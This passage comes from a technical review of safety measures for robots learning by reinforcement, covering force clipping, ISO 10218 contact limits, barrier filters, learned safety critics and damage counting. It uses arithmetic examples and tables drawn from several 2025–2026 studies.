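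The clip also limits force only at the hand, so the elbow may press harder. For example, if a joint at the base of the arm produces 20 N at a hand 80 cm away, the same torque produces 80 N against something that blocks the arm 20 cm from the joint.

Compliant control does not identify what the robot is touching, and a force of 20 N may be right for an Ethernet plug but far too much for a flower stem. But the clip limits force directly, whereas an anchor to the VLA policy limits only the commands, so using both is useful. The clip also works from the first trial and with any policy, including a randomly initialised one. HIL-SERL relied on this kind of controller while learning on the robot, unlike the newer systems described below.

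### What ISO 10218 requires for contact with people

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, including the tool and the workpiece. Both current editions date from 2025. The second part incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

The standard requires a risk assessment of the whole application. If the design permits contact between a moving robot and a person, the force and pressure must stay below limits that depend on the body part. ISO/TS 15066 set the force limit at 140 N for a hand or finger trapped against a surface and 65 N for the face. It allowed twice the force on a hand if the contact was brief and the hand could recoil.

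A spring force of 20 N is well within these limits, but the pressure it produces may be too high. A force of 20 N through a screwdriver tip with an area of 2 square millimetres produces 1,000 N per square centimetre, while the specification's limits for the hand were about 200 to 300. An arm that meets the requirements with a padded gripper can therefore fail them with a screwdriver.

If the design doesn't permit contact, the robot needs a fence, or sensors that stop it before a person can reach it. Designers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot takes half a second to detect someone and stop, it has to react when the person is still 0.8 metres away, plus a margin for its own movement and for sensor error. A person who resets the scene by hand between trials comes much closer than that, so a monitored function has to keep the robot still during the reset.

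Reinforcement learning complicates the assessment because training changes the policy, so forces measured with one version are weak evidence about the forces a later version will produce. The protection has to hold for any command the policy might issue, which favours limits in the controller over limits the policy has learned. The standard also concerns injury to people, and doesn't limit how hard a robot may press on an object such as an Ethernet port.

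### Barrier filters

A *collision filter* tries to prevent contact altogether, using an estimate of where the obstacles are. One common design is the *control barrier filter*. If $h$ is the distance from the hand to the nearest obstacle, the filter allows the distance to shrink only at a rate proportional to the distance that remains:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

When the hand is 10 cm from the obstacle and the rate constant $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the hand may approach at no more than $2 \times 0.10 = 0.2$ metres per second. At 5 cm, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. A hand that starts 10 cm away and always moves at the limit is 1.4 cm away after one second and 2 mm away after two, and in theory never reaches the obstacle.

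When the policy's command $u_{\text{policy}}$ breaks this rule, the filter picks the allowed command nearest to it:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(u) \ge -\alpha h$$

Suppose the policy commands the hand to move at 0.5 metres a second towards an obstacle and 0.1 sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed alone. It has to check every command in a chunk, because a hand that kept moving at 0.2 metres a second for eight commands, sent at ten a second, would travel 16 cm, far enough to hit an obstacle 10 cm away.

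The guarantee holds only if the estimate of $h$ is right. If the camera places the obstacle 4 cm too far away, the filter still calculates a distance of 4 cm when the hand touches the obstacle, so it allows 0.08 metres a second. If the camera misses the obstacle, as a depth camera may miss a clean glass, the filter applies no constraint and lets the full 0.5 metres a second through. A safety margin of 5 cm would cover the first error but not the second, and it would keep the hand 5 cm away from everything.

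Insertion tasks expose a different weakness, because the filter also treats the socket as an obstacle. It limits the plug's approach speed to 2 mm/s at a distance of 1 mm and to zero at the surface, so the plug never enters. If an engineer exempts the socket from the rule, the filter no longer protects the part the robot is most likely to damage.

Safety filters can make a policy fail its task even in open space. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains VLA policies inside a video model, tested a barrier filter called AEGIS on 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target. On average, the filter raised the share of collision-free trials from 64% to 82% but lowered task success from 52% to 32%. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that small corrections by the same filter during a grasp often made the gripper miss, while large detours took the arm into positions unlike those in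 the demonstrations, from which the VLA policy struggled to continue. Both papers present rival methods, which could bias the comparison, though Zou, Yu and colleagues tuned AEGIS separately for each task.

Some hazards involve no collision. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe and dangerous tasks that need the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. A rule based on distance treats the two alike. Fine-tuning VLA policies on safe demonstrations alone made them better at the safe tasks but also more likely to complete the dangerous ones, both in simulation and on a physical arm.

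### Steering around obstacles with VLA-Stem

A filter corrects one command at a time and ignores where the rest of the chunk was heading. VLA-Stem replaces it with a small learned policy that receives the whole chunk as a planned path:

1. The frozen VLA policy, $\pi_{0.5}$ in the main experiments, produces an action chunk.
2. Software converts the chunk into a series of future hand positions.
3. At every control step, the small policy receives this path, the robot's joint positions, and the position and size of each obstacle. It outputs the command that the robot executes.

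The small policy is trained in simulation with reinforcement learning. It is rewarded for finishing the task, penalized for collisions, and given a bonus for staying close to the planned path. The bonus depends on the distance to the nearest upcoming stretch of the path, regardless of when the hand should have been there. The robot can therefore wait for a moving obstacle to pass and then continue along the path from where it stopped. When the small policy instead had to match the VLA policy's command at each step, average success on one task, putting objects into a container, fell from 63% to 30%.

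Zou and colleagues tested three simulated tasks, each with stationary and with moving obstacles. VLA-Stem finished without a collision in 52.8% of trials, compared with 23.7% for the better of two versions of the barrier filter. Most of this gain came from finishing the task more often, since VLA-Stem collided in 21% of trials and that filter in 29%. Collision rates alone can mislead. When the researchers removed the VLA policy's path from the small policy's input and reward, the robot collided in under 2% of cube-task trials with moving obstacles, but it never picked up the cube.

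The group then ran the trained policy on a real UR7e arm, with 15 trials per task and obstacle type. Collisions fell from 73–100% of trials to 20–40%, and success rose from at most 20% to 47–60%. These are large improvements, but a robot that still hits the obstacle in at least one trial out of five needs another layer of protection. The test also avoided the hardest part of the problem, locating the obstacles, because they carried printed markers that an extra camera could detect.

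This test involved no learning on the physical robot. The small policy had learned to follow paths from a frozen VLA policy. If on-robot reinforcement learning changed those paths, as it does in EXPO-FT, the small policy might follow them less well. Zou and colleagues leave limits on contact and force to future work, so the method doesn't yet address insertion.

### Estimating which states are still recoverable

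Distance alone is a poor measure of danger because a faster robot needs more room to stop. Suppose a robot's hand is moving towards a wall 10 cm away and can brake at 1 m/s². At 0.4 m/s it needs 8 cm to stop. At 0.5 m/s it needs 12.5 cm, so a collision is already inevitable. *Reachability* analysis is a method from control theory for finding the boundary beyond which the robot can no longer avoid a violation. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative during a violation. The safety value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will reach from that state if it acts as safely as it can.

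Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a critic to estimate this value from camera images. Its target is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An ordinary critic adds up rewards, while this one carries the worst margin backwards. If the margins along the best available path are 5, 3, −1 and 4, their sum is a reassuring 11. The smallest is −1, and with $\gamma$ close to 1 that is roughly the value the critic learns for the starting state.

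One method estimates a safety margin from camera images by having a vision-language model score each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. It combines these scores and calibrates the result with one label per trial, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

The critic then determines what the policy learns from each state. Training uses only the task reward if the policy's action looks recoverable, and otherwise ignores the task and pushes the action towards a higher safety value. After training, the robot runs the policy without the critic, so nothing stops a bad command and ShieldVLA is not a safety layer in the strict sense. The same kind of critic could veto commands during operation, but it would still miss hazards that the cameras don't show or that the scoring model overlooks.

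All the results come from simulation, and Tayal and Nambi name physical robots as a next step. They compare ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, an earlier method that subtracts a weighted safety cost from the reward everywhere. They report that the violation cost fell by an average of 57% across five benchmarks, but their figures for each benchmark give a mean reduction of about 47%. The success rate rose by an average of 13 percentage points. On the one task with a fixed robot arm, reaching past a small cylinder, the success rate rose from 34% to 45% and the violation cost fell from 13.4 to 3.5.

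Replacing the vision-language model's scores with a plain collision signal further lowered the violation cost on the arm task, to 1.2, but also reduced the success rate to 25%. The detailed scores seem to have led the policy to work near the obstacle more often.

Tayal and Nambi list as a limitation that the critic also needs enough experience close to the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. A simulated robot can crash as often as necessary, but collecting the same experience on a physical robot would mean many near misses and some collisions.

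### Practising collisions in a video model

*SafeDojo*, from a group that includes researchers at Peking University, avoids these collisions by having the VLA policy practise in a world model. The world model is a video generator fine-tuned to predict what the camera will show if the robot executes a given chunk of commands. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability that each command in the next chunk will cause a collision.

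For each starting image, the policy makes 16 imagined attempts. The algorithm compares each attempt with the other 15, which gives a task advantage $A^r$ and a cost advantage $A^c$, and combines them:

$$A = A^r - \eta A^c$$

An attempt with a lower predicted collision risk than the others therefore gets a higher score. The weight $\eta$ rises when the average predicted risk exceeds a budget of 0.2 and falls when the risk is below that budget.

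The networks learned about collisions from 1,500 simulated trials for each group of four tasks, and half of those trials included a collision. The researchers then adapted the system to real robots with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so collecting the training data required no physical collisions.

In simulation, *SafeDojo* completed 53.3% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA. When the obstacles were in positions not used in training, the two methods had nearly the same rate, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

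The results on real Franka arms were better. Each method had ten trials on each of five tasks, all with a box in the robot's path. The table gives averages in percent. WoVR also trains a policy in a world model, but without a safety cost.

| Method | Task success | Success without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20 | 10 |
| Imitation with the AEGIS filter | 18 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety cost (SafeVLA) | 40 | 36 |
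| World model without a safety cost (WoVR) | 66 | 22 |
| World model with a safety cost | 76 | 70 |

WoVR completed 33 of its 50 trials but hit the box in 22 of those. *SafeDojo* completed 38 and hit the box in 3. Ten trials per task give only rough results for each task, but a difference this large over 50 trials is unlikely to be luck. The difference is good evidence that a policy can learn to avoid an obstacle without first hitting it on a real robot.

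These runs tested the finished policy and involved no learning on the arms. The collision labels record only whether contact occurred, so the policy cannot learn from them to distinguish a brush from a hard blow, or how firmly to press on a socket. One task required putting bread into a toaster, but none required a tight fit. The predicted video also becomes less accurate with each chunk, which matters for an insertion that depends on a millimetre of contact late in the trial.

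### When the robot executes a different action

None of these three systems has run while a physical robot was learning. Adding a filter to on-robot reinforcement learning creates another difficulty, because the robot may not execute the action the policy chose.

Suppose the policy commands a speed of 0.5 metres per second towards a cup, the safety filter reduces it to 0.2, and the trial succeeds. If the replay buffer stores the policy's command, the critic wrongly credits the success to 0.5. The policy then keeps commanding that speed, which becomes dangerous as soon as the filter fails to detect a cup. If the buffer stores the executed command, an off-policy critic can learn the correct value of moving at 0.2, just as it learns from human takeovers. But it gets no data on 0.5, so its estimate for that speed remains a guess, and the actor may keep choosing it. Storing both commands, with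 a small penalty whenever the filter intervenes, would teach the policy to stay within the limits, but might also make it avoid useful actions near them.

Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own actions have a more basic problem when another controller intervenes. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, July 2026) studies this problem in simulated walking robots. When a robot tips outside a safe region, a separate recovery controller takes over and tries to bring it back upright. The recorded trial then contains actions from both the policy and the recovery controller. An ordinary update treats them all as the policy's own, so it gives the policy credit for rescues it didn't perform.

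A standard remedy, importance sampling, weights each action by how likely the policy was to choose it, relative to the controller that did. This fails if the recovery controller always gives the same action in the same state, because it then has no probability density to divide by. SafeExplorer leaves the recovery actions out of the sum instead:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t m_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big) R\Big]$$

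Here $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the network's weights that makes an action more likely, and $R$ is the return of the whole trial. The factor $m_t$ is 1 when the policy was in control and 0 when the recovery controller was. If the policy took 70 steps of a trial and the recovery controller took 30, only the 70 contribute to the sum. The return still covers all 100, so the policy can learn to avoid actions that led to a failed recovery. Leaving out the 30 introduces no bias because the recovery controller's behavior in a given state doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

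Besides this correction, the full system uses what happened during a rescue to calculate the value of the state where the rescue began, and it trains the policy to imitate recovery actions only from successful rescues. The table shows the average number of falls during training. PPO ran without a recovery controller, unlike the other three versions.

| Simulated robot | PPO | Uncorrected update | Corrected update only | Full system |
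|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 3,899 | 165 | 306 | 15 |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 4,505 | 50,011 | 866 |
| Unitree Go1 (four legs) | 17,458 | 2,844 | 972 | 830 |

The full system fell far less often than PPO and matched or exceeded its reward. But the correction by itself helped only on the Go1, and on the Ant it led to more falls than using no recovery controller. The correction removes a bias but also discards every step of a rescue, and the Ant's recovery controller was the least reliable of the three. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the full system's good result on the Ant mainly to imitating successful rescues.

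The comparison with PPO also leaves out the falls from when the recovery controllers were learning. If those falls are all counted against a single training run, the reduction in falls shrinks from a factor of about 255 to 21 on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2 on the Ant, and from 21 to 3 on the Go1. A team could spread them over several runs by reusing the controller.

### A weak recovery controller can be worse than none

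A fourth simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, shows how much depends on the recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues replaced only this controller and rated each one they tried by its *catch rate*, the share of near-falls from which it brought the robot back.

| Recovery controller | Falls during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
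| Catches 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Catches 58% (weaker pretrained checkpoint) | 115,608 | 30 |

With the weaker pretrained recovery controller, which the researchers trained separately from the task policy, the robot fell three times as often as with no recovery controller and learned almost nothing. The controller that caught 72% of falls did no better. The takeovers kept the policy from learning to walk, so it kept stumbling and handing control to a recovery controller that often failed.

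Even with the best controller, reward was 25% lower than with PPO. When the researchers switched the controller off after training, reward dropped from 636 to 260. The policy had learned to rely on the controller, so this safety layer would have to stay in place.

The results come from walking robots in simulation and may not hold for an arm that retracts from a jammed plug, but the advice to test a recovery controller before relying on it probably still applies. Daneshmand and colleagues test each controller by starting it in 200 states from which the robot would nearly always fall without help. This test is easy to run in simulation, but on a physical robot, the controller with a 58% catch rate would fall 84 times.

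## Measured damage and unsafe motion during training

Daneshmand and colleagues let one simulated robot fall 120,000 times and counted every fall. Nobody would repeat that on a physical arm, so evidence about harm during on-robot reinforcement learning has to come from training runs that had another purpose, usually to show that a robot had become faster or more reliable.

### What the main systems report about harm

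The table collects the evidence on harm from six systems, with a question that each leaves open.

| System | Evidence about harm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Training did not damage the motherboard's components, and the computer booted afterwards | How hard the arm pressed, and how often the operator prevented damage |
| EXPO-FT | Interventions fell to zero, and every final test trial succeeded | Whether early trials were rougher without pretraining |
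| RL Token | Success rates, throughput, and more failures in training when the actor couldn't see the VLA policy's proposal | Whether failed or very fast insertions strained the port |
| RECAP | A trained policy made espresso for 13 hours, and damaged boxes affect the success labels for box assembly | How many repairs the robots needed during training |
| BEE | Early motion looked smoother than RL Token's | How much the forces and speeds differed |
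| *ROVE* | Success rates, and unstable or hesitant motion when an operator first took over | What repeated failed insertions did to the toaster and the robot's fingers |

HIL-SERL, the only one of the six without a pretrained robot policy, gives the clearest statement about damage, but that statement covers one set of parts and includes no rate.

Failure counts are a poor substitute for damage counts. In the Ethernet task of Xu and colleagues, a small error in angle or a hesitant push typically makes the connector catch on the housing. More failures therefore probably mean more of these contacts, but a light touch and a bent pin count the same. Equipment is part of the problem in *ROVE*, because the humanoid has no touch sensors in its hands and can't directly record how hard its fingers press.

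Chen and colleagues observed more collisions when they trained from scratch, but did not count them. Repeating EXPO-FT's test without pretraining, this time with a force log, would show whether the pretrained policy made individual trials gentler. Even a list of automatic stops that gave the trial for each one would help. RoboFuME's arm, for example, already stopped whenever it exceeded its torque limit.

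### Counting collisions on a real arm

*Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small group can count collisions on hardware. A robot arm uses a hook to lift one of two bars off a moving conveyor without hitting the other bar or the rollers. The policy adapts a single demonstrated path to the bars' positions. It learns entirely in simulation, where it receives a penalty for coming too close to an obstacle.

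In ten runs on the real arm, an earlier version of the method collided seven times and removed the bar once. The new version collided once and removed the bar nine times. If both versions had the same true collision rate, a difference this large would occur in about 2% of such tests. A third method collided twice but never removed a bar, because it stayed away from the crowded part of the conveyor, so collision rates can mislead when reported without success rates.

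Haque and colleagues also report that, in its closest runs, the robot came within 1 mm of an obstacle with the earlier version and 27 mm with the new one. Measuring this distance gives information about every run, including those without a collision. It wouldn't suit plugging in a cable, where the distance always ends at zero, but the peak force in each trial could be used instead.

Neither version used a VLA policy or learned on the arm, so these results don't show how often a robot collides during training.

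### How OopsieVerse calculates damage

Simulators can record harm more systematically. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every object in a simulated household a health of 100 and reduces it when something hits, squeezes, heats or wets the object. An object's health is that of its most damaged part.

For mechanical damage, the software splits the contact forces on each part into two sums. $F_\parallel$ is the force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, which is large in a drop or a collision. $F_\perp$ is the rest, which is large when something presses the part against a fixed surface. The damage $d$ in one simulation step is

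$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp, \qquad d = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the effective load, $\mathcal{E}$ is the load the object can withstand, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly it loses health above that load. Users choose all four settings for each object. The paper's own choices include these:

| Object | Weight of impacts, $\alpha$ | Weight of steady pressure, $\beta$ | Threshold, $\mathcal{E}$ | Damage rate, $\Lambda$ |
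|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Plate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1.0 | 70 | 0.2 |

The wine glass takes no damage from a 15 N impact but loses all its health in a single step at 16 N. The plate survives impacts of up to 50 N and loses all its health at 60 N.

The robot's settings make the score a poor measure of damage to the robot itself. A steady force of 100 N lowers its health by 6 points per step, but an impact of 1,000 N along the direction of acceleration counts as a load of only 10, far below the threshold. A robot could repeatedly hit a table with its arm and keep a health of 100. A team that wanted the score to reflect gearbox damage would have to raise $\alpha$.

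Balaji and colleagues describe their damage models as approximations that may differ from real damage. The published formula omits the length of a simulation step. If a simulator takes twice as many steps per second, the same steady push counts as twice the damage, so scores from different simulators may not be comparable.

### Successful trials that cause damage

Even before reinforcement learning, a VLA policy can be rough. Balaji and colleagues ran Nvidia's GR00T, without fine-tuning it on the tasks, for 30 episodes per task. The table shows some of the results, in percent. A completion counted as safe only if it caused no damage.

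| Simulated task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92 | 4 |
| Open a single door | 92 | 32 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92 | 12 |
| Turn on a stove | 88 | 8 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20 | 20 |

Across the last four tasks, GR00T completed 73% of episodes but only 18% safely, so about a quarter of its successes were free of damage. $\pi_0$ completed 17.5%, none of them safely. The standard is strict, because a single step above the threshold makes a completion unsafe, and the results depend on thresholds that the researchers chose. Still, they are a reason to measure how roughly the base policy moves before attributing rough motion to reinforcement learning.

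Some of the roughness can come from the demonstrations. Balaji and colleagues had people steer a simulated robot, and in some sessions a display showed each object's health. They trained one policy on demonstrations made without the display. They trained another on demonstrations from both kinds of session, after removing episodes in which any object's health fell below 95. They then tested each policy on a real Franka arm, with ten trials of putting a cereal box on a shelf near fragile objects and ten of pouring water near a laptop.

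| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without the health display | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Both kinds, with damaging episodes removed | 15 | 13 | 3 |

The two policies succeeded about equally often, but the first one knocked over fragile objects or spilled water on the laptop in three quarters of its trials. Neither was a VLA policy, and both received the objects' positions instead of camera images. A VLA policy trained on careless demonstrations could have the same problem, and an anchor to that policy would then keep reinforcement learning close to its careless movements.

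### Reinforcement learning with a damage penalty

Balaji and colleagues also subtracted damage from the reward during reinforcement learning:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mechanical}} + d_{\text{thermal}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

The weight $w$ sets how much task reward the robot should give up to avoid damage. The experiments used three starting points, all in simulation. A safe completion meant finishing the task with every object's health above 95.

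| Starting point | Task | Training steps | Safe completion before or without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy steered by DSRL | Shelve a cereal box | 520,000 | 13% (before reinforcement learning) | 33% |
| Imitation policy with all weights trainable | Move a cup of water | 30,000 | 20% (before reinforcement learning) | 100% |
| Random weights | Place a plate | 100,000 | Almost 0% (reinforcement learning without the penalty) | Over 80% |

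The plate experiment isolates the effect of the penalty, because both versions used reinforcement learning and only the reward differed. Without the penalty, the robot learned to drop the plate, which brought it to the target sooner. With the penalty, it put the plate down more gently.

The starting figures for the two imitation policies were measured before any reinforcement learning, so a comparison with them can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of further training. The penalty is still a likely cause of the improvement, because the cup policy already completed every trial before training, and the steered policy's completion rate stayed about level while its damage fell.

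The 80% and 33% in the table come from different tasks, so they don't show that training from scratch is safer than steering a pretrained policy. The plate learner started with the plate in its gripper and received the exact positions of the gripper and plate as six numbers. The cereal-box policy worked from images and had to avoid several fragile objects. It had learned from 45 demonstrations, and Balaji and colleagues picked it for this test because it was the most likely to behave unsafely. A policy trained on careless demonstrations may also have few gentle movements for DSRL to select. None of the three policies was a VLA policy.

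The percentages also describe the policies after training. A learner that ends with 80% safe completions may have broken hundreds of simulated plates during training. To test whether pretraining reduces this damage, a group could train all three kinds of learner on the plate task with the same reward and add up the damage over all episodes. Balaji and colleagues already plot damage over the course of training, so the software can measure this.

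### Falls and worn parts on legged robots

In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) count failures during training. They train a policy to make legged robots walk at a commanded speed, using a neural network to predict how the robot will move. The network is pretrained on simulated motion, but the walking policy starts from scratch. During online learning, the policy also controls one robot directly, and they use the resulting data to update the prediction network.

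That robot, a simulated stand-in for a real one, failed more than 20 times on average during online learning. Li and colleagues give these failures as a reason not to run this stage on hardware. If each fall of a real robot had a 5% chance of breaking an expensive part, 20 falls would have a 64% chance of breaking at least one.

The policy often failed because it exploited small errors in the prediction network, not simply because it explored at random. It chose movements that the network wrongly predicted would go well. The same problem occurs when a critic overestimates the value of an unfamiliar action. Pretraining one part of a system therefore doesn't necessarily prevent harm when another part starts from scratch and learns to exploit the pretrained part's errors.

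*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged robot that learns to walk from scratch on real hardware in about an hour. The team gave it larger motors than walking requires so that it could withstand random exploration. They report 15 training runs of 80 minutes each, or 20 hours in all, across two algorithms and two versions of the robot. A leg broke during one of the learning experiments, and a missing screw may have contributed. The team repaired the leg within ten minutes and carried on.

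Other damage built up slowly. The robot wore holes in its feet until the team gave it rubbery plastic socks. Walking ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction under the feet. A count of breakages would miss this wear, which affects learning as well as repair costs because old trials in the replay buffer were recorded before the feet changed.

One of the algorithms normally starts with 5,000 random actions. Lupu and colleagues cut this to 2,000, or about four minutes of movement, partly because random actions could damage the robot, and final performance was about the same. A pretrained policy can replace this phase. Xu and colleagues, for instance, fill the replay buffer with trials by the VLA policy before their new actor takes control. This removes one source of rough motion, but the actor's later exploration can still be rough.

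### What a record without damage can prove

Suppose a robot completes 30 trials and damages nothing. If the true chance of damage in each trial is $p$, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

A policy that damages something in almost 10% of trials still has a one-in-twenty chance of completing 30 trials without damage. Zero damage in 30 trials therefore puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the true damage rate at nearly 10%. For larger numbers of trials, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of this bound.

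| Trials without damage | Highest damage rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The final tests had 30 trials per task for EXPO-FT and 50 for Xu and colleagues. These are enough to show a large improvement in success, but they could easily miss damage that happens once in a hundred trials. Xu and colleagues' training runs were much longer, at 400 to 1,000 trials per task, so a damage log from training would support a tighter bound on the damage rate than the final test. That rate would be an average over a changing policy, though, and the finished policy's rate could be higher or lower.

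The bound also assumes that someone would notice the damage. If inspections catch only half of it, 30 trials with no recorded damage are compatible with a damage rate of 19%. A connector that still works may have worn contacts, and a gearbox can lose teeth long before the arm stops working.

Comparing two learners takes more trials. A group would need about 1,500 trials with each learner to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between damage rates of 1% and 0.2%. At one minute per trial, including the reset, that is 25 hours for each. Unsafe motions are more common than damage, so they are easier to compare. Distinguishing rates of 10% and 5% would take about 430 trials each. If the group instead compared average peak force, and the averages differed by half a standard deviation, about 63 trials each would be enough. The group could run those in an afternoon, though force is only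 a proxy for damage.

### Expected harm

The expected number of damaging events matters less if each one is cheap. A fuller measure of harm is

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{trials} \times \text{chance of an event per trial} \times \text{cost per event}$$

In a hypothetical example, a learner that starts from scratch needs 2,000 trials and causes damage in 1% of them, or 20 trials. A learner that starts from a VLA policy needs 200 trials and causes damage in 0.2% of them, or 0.4 trials on average. The second learner's damage costs more in total only if each damaging trial costs over 50 times as much. If the first learner ruins a $5 foam block each time, its total is $100. The second would match that if each damaging trial cost $250, more than a cable but less than many grippers.

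The factor of 50 assumes that pretraining cuts the number of trials to a tenth and the risk in each trial to a fifth. Learning took longer in EXPO-FT's test without pretraining, which supports the assumption of fewer trials, though not the tenfold figure. The test doesn't support the assumption of lower risk per trial. If pretraining cut the number of trials to a third and left the risk per trial unchanged, the pretrained learner would do more harm overall once each of its accidents was more than three times as harmful as those of a learner without pretraining, which could happen if it handled a glass cup instead of a plastic one.

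An average of 0.4 events means a 33% chance of at least one. A team that expects no breakages may skip the precautions that a team expecting 20 would take, such as buying spare parts and putting a tray under the robot, and a breakage would then cost more.

The risk of damage can vary between trials, so the average may not show when supervision matters most. Suppose the learner from scratch causes damage in 5% of its first 300 trials and 0.3% of the remaining 1,700. The total is still about 20 events, but 15 of them come early, when an operator expects trouble. Suppose the pretrained learner has a risk of 0.1% in 150 trials and 0.5% in 50 trials during a temporary loss of performance, as might happen in a case like the BEE comparison. The expected total is still 0.4 events, but more than half of that comes from a quarter of the trials, after the operator has watched the robot do well.

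The result also depends on when counting starts. SafeExplorer's count, for example, included falls from training the recovery controllers. Collecting demonstrations wears out robots too. When the demonstrations train a general VLA policy, that wear can be divided among many tasks, but wear from demonstrations collected for one task should count toward that task's total.

### Faster trials and harder impacts

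Reinforcement learning can raise the cost per event by making the robot faster. A moving arm's energy is

$$E = \tfrac12 m v^2$$

where $m$ is the moving mass and $v$ its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy available to break something.

On the Ethernet task, training cut the median trial time from 4.6 seconds to 1.3. If the robot had followed the same path 3.5 times as fast throughout, its kinetic energy would have been about 12 times as high. The average number of steps only halved, which would correspond to twice the speed and four times the energy.

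These figures probably overstate the increase, because the base policy spent part of its time probing the port, whereas the trained policy usually inserted the plug in one fluid motion. Less probing shortens a trial without making the arm move faster. The table shows the size of this effect, assuming that the direct approach covers the same distance before and after training. The last column gives the peak force for an arm that originally hit with 27 N, using the earlier formula for a hard impact, in which peak force is proportional to speed.

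| Part of the original 4.6 s spent probing | Increase in speed | Increase in energy | Peak force after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 times | 12 times | 95 N |
| 2.6 s | 1.5 times | 2.4 times | 42 N |
| 3.3 s | None | None | 27 N |

Probing may also involve several touches, so removing it can reduce gradual wear while greater speed increases damage from hard contact. Suppose the base policy touches a part four times at 27 N and the trained policy touches it once at 95 N. With OopsieVerse's settings for a plate, the four light touches do no damage, and the hard one removes all the plate's health. If the trained policy touches at 42 N instead, it does no damage either. Gradual wear has no minimum force, so one firm touch could wear the part less than four light ones.

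The robot hand's speed just before contact can distinguish these cases, unlike total trial time. On this task, Xu and colleagues' actor already receives the hand's position, so its speed can be calculated from the change in position between commands.
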